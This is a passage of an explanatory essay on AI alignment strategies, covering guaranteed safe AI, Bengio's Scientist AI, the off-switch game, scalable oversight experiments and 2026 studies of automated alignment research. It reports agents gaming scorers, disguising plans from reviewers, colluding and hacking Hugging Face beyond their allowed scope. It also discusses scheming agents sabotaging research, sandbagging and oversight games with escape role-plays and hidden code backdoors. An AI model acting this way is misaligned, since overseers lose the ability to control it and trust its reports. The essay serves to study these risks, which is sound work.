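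This is a sensible order of work, and it would catch some of the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues, who propose similar experiments. But people would still have to make a conceptual judgement about whether success on string theory carries over to alignment. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* notes that capabilities work never ultimately depends on such a judgement, because its results must show up in revenue or chip production. Carlsmith expects businesses to work hard on ways to judge AI output in general, since they want to automate biology and many other fields. He concedes that their solutions might arrive too late, and that a mistake in those fields usually does less harm.

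### Agents that sabotage the work

A scheming agent would make all of this harder. It could hide flaws in its research or pretend to be less able than it is. Experiments on how AI behaves would also lose much of their value, because the agent could behave well on every problem people can check and cheat on the rest. Carlsmith compares this to a manager reviewing an employee's code. The review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee has deliberately hidden.

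Carlsmith sees three ways round this. Scheming might not arise in the AIs that people want to use. If it does, people might detect or prevent it. Failing that, they might still get good research out of an AI that is working against them, though he finds this option quite scary. They would have to recognise bad research from the work alone, and Leike's argument about judging is weakest there.

Some kinds of help are safe whatever the agent wants. Leike gives the example of an AI that proves mathematical theorems, since a simple program can check each proof and reject any that is wrong. For other work, Hubinger has more hope for methods that look inside a model, because a more capable AI can pretend to be aligned more convincingly but may be no better at avoiding the thought that it is pretending. He would also restrict what the agents can do, so that even a fairly misaligned one would find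 sabotage difficult. He regards these restrictions as a second line of defence that would work only until the agents reached a certain level of ability.

Carlsmith expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of alignment research at the level of the best human experts. Somebody will therefore probably have an AI that can help with alignment at some point before control is lost. The difficulty is getting that help safely and in time. Pessimists sometimes draw a less hopeful conclusion from a similar premise, objecting that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to use.

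### When capability research speeds up too

An AI that can do alignment research can probably also do the research that makes AI more capable. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (2025), a talk at Anthropic, Carlsmith says that a developer must never build an AI more capable than the most capable one it knows how to make safe. If AI accelerates only capability research, while safety depends on a small number of humans, who work slowly, he expects a disaster unless making AI safe is easy or developers hold back.

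It would be less alarming if AI sped up capabilities and safety research equally, but safety work could still fall behind. Suppose a new generation of AI arrives every year, and making it safe takes nine months. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, a new generation arrives about every five weeks and the safety work takes about four, so it still fits. But if one of the nine months consists of human review that cannot go any faster, the safety work takes almost eight weeks, and the next generation arrives before it is finished.

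Leike replied to this objection in 2022 that he thought companies would automate capability research as soon as they could, whatever alignment researchers did. He argued that once AI does both capability and alignment research, a company that falls behind on safety can move computing power from the first to the second, which is easier than asking its staff to stop work that excites them. A company could therefore keep the two in balance, but Leike's own experience at OpenAI is a reason to doubt that it would. Carlsmith says he has no clever answer to the shortage of time and money, and thinks developers will also have to slow down.

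Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks such efforts could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, according to Transformer. His estimate assumes that governments have the political will to coordinate internationally and that safety work gets significant investment. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. Transformer also quotes Stuart Russell, who believes that safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation.

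In January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. This is close to Greenblatt's 7%, but Greenblatt's figure is what he thinks the world could achieve by trying very hard.

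## The view that AI can be built safe from the start

Dalrymple has also worked on a plan that would not depend on today's training methods producing safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that the developers of a dangerous AI should have to give a quantitative guarantee of its safety. Tests can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. For example, OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

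Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thinks the danger starts with training by reward. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he, Cohen and colleagues compare it to teaching a bear cub tricks by giving it fish. Once the bear is fully grown, it can take the fish without doing the tricks. A capable AI could likewise get the most reward by seizing the computer that records its rewards and stopping people from interfering. The paper cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, this is the best long-term strategy for an AI that maximises reward. Training by reward doesn't always produce such an AI. The one in CoinRun, for example, learned to run to the end of the level instead. Bengio and colleagues don't trust training by imitation either, because an AI that learns from human writing also learns deception and self-preservation.

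Three research programmes try to avoid these dangers by changing how AI is designed. Guaranteed safe AI would let a system act only within limits proved to be safe. Bengio's "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own. Stuart Russell wants machines that pursue people's goals but remain uncertain what those goals are.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Guaranteed safe AI has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it won't, assuming the world model is right.

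Without a world model, the engineers at the chemical plant could prove that the valve never opened more than halfway, but not that the plant would never explode. With a model of how the valve affects the pressure, they could specify a maximum pressure instead. The verifier would check that each command kept the pressure below that maximum, and could allow the valve to open fully in an emergency. Nobody would need to understand the neural network that chose the command.

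Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table lists three versions of each part.

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Very strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | An opaque simulator learned from data | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Models proved to follow from the laws of physics |
| Specification | The intuitions of a panel of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to define | A complete account of what people want in every context |
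| Verifier | Improvised tests | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Developers can combine models of different strictness in one system, such as a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Undecidability theorems don't rule this out, because developers choose which system to prove safe. Melo and colleagues also recommend building AI from proven parts.

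A safety guarantee is only as reliable as the world model it is based on. If the model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps justifies only about 37% confidence (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the system will stay safe throughout, compared with about 90% for 100 steps. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and switching to a simple backup controller if any appear. Shorter periods help only if people use the pauses to correct the model, because ten periods of 100 steps with the same faulty model carry the same risk as one period of 1,000.

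### Why a proof is easier to check than to find

Writing such proofs by hand takes enormous effort even for ordinary software. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want AI to write them instead. They point out that a proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length. If each symbol could take only two values, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, strings of 100 symbols. Splitting the problem into two halves of 50 symbols each reduces the number to 2 × 2⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, which is still far too many to try without a good idea of where to look.

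A program can check a proof without such a search by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones under the permitted rules. For MetaMath, a library of formal mathematics, a 300-line program can do this in time proportional to the proof's length.

This difference would let people use an AI they don't trust. Tegmark and Omohundro would allow it to write both a program and the proof that the program is safe, but not the checker. No AI, however intelligent, could get a false proof past a correct checker. People would not have to follow the proof, but they would have to understand exactly what it proved. A misaligned AI could still exploit any difference between what was proved and what people wanted.

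Tegmark and Omohundro would also build these checks into hardware. Computer chips would run only programs that came with a valid proof, and DNA synthesizers and drones would have similar locks. Terrorists who wanted to use an AI to design a virus and spread it by drone would then face a barrier at every stage. The scheme depends on global standards, since one unprotected machine might be enough to get past a barrier.

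Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the most powerful proven systems to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. A network would discover how to do a task, and other tools would turn what it had learned into ordinary code. They concede that an AI may need human-level general intelligence to convert its own knowledge into code, and by then it might be too late. As an alternative, they suggest that a second AI examine the network from outside, but this relies on interpretability research making far more progress than MIRI expects.

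They also call their approach the only path to controllable general AI. Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every possible model has a proof. They infer that if there is no proof that a finite computer is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, which a powerful AI may find. The network with 300 sensor values does have either a dangerous input or a proof of safety, even if the only proof is a list of all 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. But nobody could write out that list, and a single dangerous input among so many might be just as hard for an attacker to find. The argument is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that other approaches can't work.

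Their hope that machines would learn to find proofs was well founded. An OpenAI system proved 56.5% of MetaMath's theorems in 2020, and one from Meta proved 82.6% in 2022. AI has since become much better at mathematics, which helps with finding proofs, but people still have to decide what to prove.

### Defining harm and modelling the world

Some safety properties are easy to state precisely, such as "nobody can log in to this computer without the right password." "Never give harmful advice" is much harder to define, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about their situation. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that an AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read an AI's beliefs. Using a simpler definition of harm could fail under Goodhart's law, because a capable AI could find actions that are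 harmless by that definition but still hurt people.

They reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do, so theirs is not the only one with this difficulty. That is only partly true, because Leike's approach relies largely on examples and human judgement, though it offers no guarantee. They argue more convincingly that narrow guarantees are useful on their own. If people could prove that an AI's computers could not be hacked and that its off switch worked, they would block some of its routes to power without having to define harm, though it could still gain power through persuasion.

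Another objection to the world model is that reality may be too complicated to describe accurately enough. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, warns that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that today's theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can forbid the AI from leaving those conditions. But physics alone is not enough. Whether a molecule is poisonous, for example, depends on details of human cells that people have to learn from observation. Hackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out.

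People are even harder to model than cells. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the verifier could account for every way a person might behave, without predicting which is most likely. This suits a self-driving car, which has to allow for a pedestrian stepping out at any moment. It would be less useful for a chatbot, because some possible reader could misuse almost any advice, so the verifier would reject nearly everything.

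They reply to the objection as a whole that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could do only if accurate models of the world were possible. But the AI's model only has to be good enough for one plan to succeed, while a guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do. The verifier could make up for this by rejecting any plan it could not model. Like the cautious inspector who rejects HaltHarm, it would then keep people safe but block many useful actions, especially in medicine, politics and business, where the models are poorest.

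### A scientist without goals

The Scientist AI would avoid some of these difficulties by not acting. Its world model would generate theories to explain what people have observed, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data. Its inference machine would then combine all these theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

Bengio and colleagues identify intelligence, the ability to act, and goals as the three elements of agency. They think most of the dangers of losing control arise only when an AI has all three. The Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but its only action would be to report probabilities, and it would have no goals. In this it would resemble a weather program trained only to forecast accurately, which has no goal of bringing about sunshine or rain, unlike a chess program, which has the goal of winning. The Scientist AI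 would be trained on a fixed set of data, so it could not improve its score by changing the world. It would also keep no memory from one question to the next, so it could not store a long-term plan there.

The Scientist AI is designed to separate what is true from what people say. A language model whose training text often includes "AI will never surpass humans" learns that people write such sentences. The Scientist AI would treat the sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, and separately estimate whether it was true, allowing that the writer may have been mistaken or lying.

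Such a system could do scientific research by suggesting the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories, which people would carry out. It could also act as a guardrail for an AI agent. Suppose an agent proposes an action, and theories with 90% of the total weight imply it is harmless, while the remaining theories give it a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall probability of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action, while a system that relied only on the most likely theory would approve it.

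This protection covers only dangers that appear in some theory the AI has found. Bengio and colleagues compare its search for theories to a person with poor sight trying to find every mountain in the world using only an altimeter. More computing power would help, and they would also give the AI all existing scientific theories, but no finite search can guarantee that it finds every important theory. Their promise that more computing power would make the AI more accurate is reassuring, but it leaves open how much is enough.

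### How a predictor could become an agent

A prediction can change what happens because people read it. If a trusted AI says a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If it says the bank is safe, they may leave their money there and the bank may survive. Either prediction could turn out to be accurate, so accuracy alone would not determine which one the AI gave, and a hidden goal could influence the choice.

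Bengio and colleagues would remove this freedom by asking the AI what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. The question about the bank then has only one correct probability. But people usually want to know what will happen if they do see the answer. A second copy of the AI could judge whether releasing the answer would do harm.

Users could also turn the predictor into an agent on purpose. A simple program could repeatedly ask it what a skilled agent would do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, and report the result in the next question. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that people can already use a basic language model in the same way. They propose having another copy of the AI refuse dangerous questions, but an owner who wanted an agent could remove this safeguard. They accept that laws and treaties will be needed as well as technical measures.

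An agent might arise inside the predictor without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues think this unlikely because the AI would favour short theories. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's initial weight, so ten bits of instructions for a hidden agent would cut that weight by a factor of 1,024. A theory that contained an agent would also have less computing power left for accurate predictions. However, a good theory of the world must already describe scheming people, and perhaps scheming AIs, so the extra instructions for an agent might be shorter than Bengio and colleagues expect. They call for more research on the problem.

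### The off-switch game

In Russell's programme, the machine still has goals but is uncertain what they are. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, studies a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. It can act without asking her, switch itself off, or propose an action and let her decide whether to switch it off.

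Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to a human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it lets the human decide and she is well informed, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does best by leaving the off switch alone. Its incentive to defer is 6 − 0 = 6, because its best alternative is to switch itself off.

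A person reaching for the off switch is only an obstacle to MIRI's AI that moves a ball up a hill, but this robot can also learn about its goal from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The robot's incentive to defer shrinks as it becomes more certain. If it is 90% sure the action is good, acting gives 7 on average and deferring gives 9, a difference of 2. At 100%, both give 10, so the robot has no incentive to defer.

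Human error also reduces the value of deferring. If the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, regardless of what the action is worth, deferring in the original example gives 6 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 4.6. At an error rate of about 43%, deferring gives 0, the same as the robot switching itself off. A more confident robot stops deferring at a much lower error rate.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Average value of acting | Value of letting an informed human decide | Human error rate above which it stops deferring | What it does then |
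|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts without asking |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts without asking |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% | Acts without asking |

The most confident robots are therefore the ones that bypass people. This is sometimes desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. But a superintelligence might regard all of us as toddlers. It would probably be right about many things, and in the model it has no reason to defer on any question where it is confident and expects us to make mistakes.

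Designers could try to keep the robot permanently unsure of what people want, but a robot that knows too little will propose the wrong actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the resulting loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They assume a particular pattern of human error, in which people seldom make mistakes when much is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of error and any beliefs the robot has, and shows that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics.

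### When the machine can learn without asking

In the basic game, the robot can learn about its goal only from the human's decision. If it could instead disable the switch and find out for itself, with certainty, whether the action was good, its average payoff would be 6, compared with 4.6 for deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise this limitation. It matters most for a superintelligence, which could learn a great deal about people without their help and might become too certain about its goal to need their decisions.

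The human may also know less than the robot, as in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). Suppose only the robot has discovered that the action is worth +10. The human still expects the action to lose 2 on average, so she rationally switches the robot off. If the robot defers to her, she misses out on the gain of 10. The robot could explain what it had found, but a misaligned robot would give her the same explanation.

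The larger difficulty is that the robot in the game starts with the right kind of goal. Developers would have to make an AI care about what people want, and MIRI argues that training doesn't let them choose what an AI cares about. The game gives developers a useful goal to aim for, but not a way to train a neural network to have that goal and keep it.

Other research on corrigibility does not rely on uncertainty. In 2015 Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an AI's goals so that it would lose nothing by being shut down. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this can at best make an AI indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such an AI has no reason to resist, but no reason to keep the switch working either. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that some learning methods can find the best behaviour for a task as if nobody had interrupted them,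 so people could stop the AI repeatedly during training without distorting what it learned. Carey and Everitt's later proof about shutdown instructability covers the user's safety as well as obedience to the switch.

The off-switch game is a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a longer interaction that Russell's group had already described, in which a human and a robot share a goal that only the human knows at first. The best strategies include the human teaching and the robot asking questions. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) treats both games as special cases of the problem of reaching agreement, and points out that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes the human and robot start with the same beliefs about the world. Two agents with the same initial beliefs can reach approximate agreement in a number of messages that does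 not depend on how many situations might arise. In Nayebi's more general model, the number does depend on this, and the resources needed can grow exponentially if the agents also have limited computing power and their messages are noisy. It may therefore be practical for a robot to ask a human about one proposed action even if it is impractical to teach the robot everything she values.

### What existed by 2026

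None of the three programmes had produced a general-purpose AI to rival those of the leading companies. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had set up a programme called Safeguarded AI, under Dalrymple, to develop the guaranteed-safe approach. Work on learned world models was at an early stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their surroundings and verify their behaviour against it as they go. It cites methods for measuring how far a learned model departs from the real environment, which is the kind of error rate a guarantee needs. The paper proposes combining these separate results but does not present a working system.

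Bengio launched a non-profit called LawZero in June 2025 to build the Scientist AI. It had 15 researchers and almost $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In August, the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant to develop safety benchmarks and algorithms (LawZero, 2025). In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that an AI trained by its method would make honest predictions without pursuing goals. Later that month, LawZero (2026) said that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. The theory had therefore been developed much further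 than it had been tested on large models.

Even a design that works may lose to a faster, less safe one, as Vinge predicted. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that much of the work of verification comes at the beginning. Once researchers have good specifications and tools, checking each new system should take much less work, whereas developers have to repeat thorough testing every time. Tegmark and Omohundro would rely on law, with chips that block unproven programs. Both replies concern a later stage and help little while the tools are still missing and competitors are already selling agents.

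Companies might be more willing to adopt the Scientist AI as a guardrail, because they could keep their agents. But Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, or the agent may find a way round it. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with the leading companies, or persuade them to build the guardrail themselves.

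## Experiments and incidents that test human oversight

Bengio's guardrail would have to be as capable as a superintelligence. People cannot be, but Leike hopes that with help from weaker AI they can judge the work of systems somewhat more capable than themselves. Researchers call methods for doing this scalable oversight. They have no superintelligence to test these methods on, so they have weaker AI models supervise stronger ones and measure how often the supervision works. In 2026 they could also study a real failure of oversight, in which hundreds of AI agents attacked another company without their developer noticing.

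### Weak teachers and strong students

In the best-known early experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues on OpenAI's Superalignment team had a small model, roughly as capable as GPT-2, answer a large set of questions. They then trained the much more capable GPT-4 on those answers, including the wrong ones. The small model stood in for people and GPT-4 for a superintelligence. If GPT-4 only learned to copy the small model, it would make the same mistakes.

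The team measured how much of the gap between teacher and student the training closed. Suppose the small model gets 60% right, and GPT-4 gets 90% right when it trains on correct answers. If GPT-4 scores 84% after training on the small model's answers, it has closed 24 of the 30 points, or 80% of the gap. When the training encouraged GPT-4 to keep its confident answers where it disagreed with its teacher, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far above the teacher. It closed much less of the gap when it had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to how companies train their models.

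The result encouraged optimists because a poor supervisor had brought out abilities it lacked. But GPT-4 had probably learned most of what it needed from human text, and it had no incentive to hide its abilities, so the experiment did not test the deception that worries MIRI.

### Guards and Houdinis

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) set up four games in which one model, the Guard, tries to oversee another, the Houdini, which is told to thwart it. They measured skill in Elo points, as in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven. They took each model's general ability from its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and rated each model separately as a Guard and as a Houdini. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead of the Guard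 in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw that the other model has put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

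Debate has the highest rate, but 51.7% is barely better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, a player acting at random would almost never win. All four rates fall further as the gap grows, which fits Yampolskiy's claim that human control declines as AI becomes more capable.

The trends with model capability are more encouraging than these rates. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. This was partly because each debater faced an opponent who could point out its errors. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers succeeded more often, but only because their flawed programs were more likely to work. Among programs that worked, those from more capable attackers were no more likely to get past the Guard.

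In an earlier debate experiment, by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, human judges answered questions about a story they had not read, after two AI models that had read it argued for different answers. The judges were right 88% of the time with the debate and 60% of the time without it. However, the debaters' advantage was that they had read the story, not that they were more intelligent. Engels and colleagues also point out that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge.

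The games are simple, and the Houdinis deceived the Guards because they were told to. The hidden flaws were often obvious to a person. In Wargames, a third model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. In 12% of the games, the person the AI was trying to manipulate was a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma. The escape rate in Wargames depends on this one model's storytelling habits, so it is poor evidence about real escapes. The comparison between games is more useful because it suggests that developers can improve their chances of successful oversight by choosing tasks that favour the overseer.

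### When a chain of overseers helps

Oversight can also work in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still, as in Leike's chain of hand-overs. The rates in the table already assume the best number of stages for each game. Engels and colleagues give a formula for the chance that every stage succeeds, which shows when using stages is worthwhile.

Suppose the final Houdini is 800 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Let A be the number of points by which the game favours the overseer when both sides are equally able. With n equal stages, each Houdini is ahead of its Guard by 800/n − A points. The Guard therefore wins a stage with probability p = 1/(1 + 10^((800/n − A)/400)), and the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ.

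| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One stage | Two stages | Four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% |

If the game favours neither side, extra stages only add chances to fail. If it favours the overseer by 400 points, four stages raise the success rate from 9% to 33%. Leike's plan would therefore work only if judging work stayed easier than producing it, even when the AI is trying to deceive its judges. The calculation also treats the stages as independent, though Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors in one may affect the next.

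Success rates like these are far below what regulators demand of other dangerous technologies. The American standard for nuclear reactors is less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. The risk also accumulates with each new system. If people oversee one new system a year and run a 1% risk of permanently losing control each time, their chance of still being in control falls to 50% after 69 years. At a 10% risk, it falls to 50% in less than seven years.

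### AI agents that repair AI models

Leike's plan also requires AI that can do alignment research, and Anthropic has published the strongest evidence that AI can do some of it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behaviour out of a small model. For up to 48 hours, they repeatedly read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip and checked the score.

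The score combined three to five tests, and a method got zero if it failed to improve any of them. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities. They then ran a test the agents had never seen, to check that the model's behaviour had really changed. For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this hidden test. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

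For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Starting the agents off with a human idea did not improve their results.

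Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the agents could learn from their scores while the researchers had to submit an idea without trying it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. A few rounds of testing might have fixed that. The agents' result was also the best of about 150, and the best of many noisy measurements is usually partly luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied at random with a standard deviation of two points, the top one would look about five points better than it was.

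A smaller trial came closer to one of Leike's hand-overs. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The training used only about 2,400 examples. On an automated audit of the ten failures, the resulting model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the early Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 on a general index of capability compared with Sonnet 5's 156.

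A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the 39 produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as their best. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did the final check on suspected cheats, and the same model powered the agents. A model may overlook the same problems in a copy's work as in its own. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

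The study supports Leike's hope of turning research goals into measurements, at least for failures that people already know how to measure. It doesn't resolve Bowkis and colleagues' concern about research that people have to judge because it can't be scored. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly for that reason. They expect progress to slow, because a fault that appears only after an agent has worked for days cannot be tested every half hour. Capability research may keep getting quicker feedback, which would worsen the shortage of time that MIRI fears.

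### Two rejected papers

Much research has no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with such work, using the research questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a conference.

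They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed in advance had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering. They started with sensible ideas, abandoned the most ambitious ones after small and unconvincing tests, and presented the failures as findings. Both agents had spent less than half of the $3,000 when they finished.

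The agents also asked AI reviewers for comments on their drafts. The reviewer built into their set-up never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it noticed many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. But it mixed serious faults with trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, as Leike's plan requires. They also acknowledge that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

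Unlike some of the agents in Anthropic's study, these agents did not seem to cheat. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents gave up their initial, more marketable claims when the experiments failed.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. Repeating one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. For now, the study suggests that AI is weakest at research that no automatic test can score. This weakness would delay automated alignment research, but also the automated capability research that makes the worst case urgent.

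### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the non-profit METR carried out with Redwood Research. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026).

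The agents were trying to pass their exercises, but an estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets are impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents given one of these targets looked for other ways to get a passing score. They could produce the right answers within hours, but they expected OpenAI to check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had apparently not set up such a check.

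The agents were well organised. One handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed work on to further agents. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the group. Many knew they were breaking the rules. Großmann quotes one that noted the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. At least one agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious.

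MIRI predicted that AI would become more single-minded as it got better at long tasks, and the attack supports this. OpenAI called the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the activity, the "highly-persistent internal model". MIRI also expects such an AI to have lasting goals and to protect itself, but the attack provides much less evidence of that. The agents were trying to pass a test, and some gave up their own prospects to help others pass. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people, although they tried to alter records to fool the automatic scorer. This is only partly reassuring, because a scorer is also a form of oversight.

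The attack gives more reason to doubt that AIs of similar strength will expose each other's misbehaviour. These agents had no shared history, yet they were cooperating to cheat within hours of discovering each other. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had sometimes rewarded collaboration with other agents. This might explain the cooperation, but the investigators were not allowed to pursue the question.

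Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly describe the attack as a failure of ordinary security, because OpenAI meant to isolate the agents but left a gap. People also regained control. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, and it was deactivated afterwards. The incident was therefore far from a loss of control in the strict sense. Still, a leading AI company was testing its agents' ability to hack and failed to notice that they were hacking somebody else.

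Garriga-Alonso would expect developers to learn from such a failure, while MIRI would expect them to draw the wrong lesson. In a personal post, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, so the company evidently did not treat the attack as harmless.

### Investigating agents with agents

The investigation of the attack shows how Wiener's fear that people would understand a machine too late could come true with AI. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, they contained about two billion words in total. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them all once.

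Three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. They overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one chart, and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

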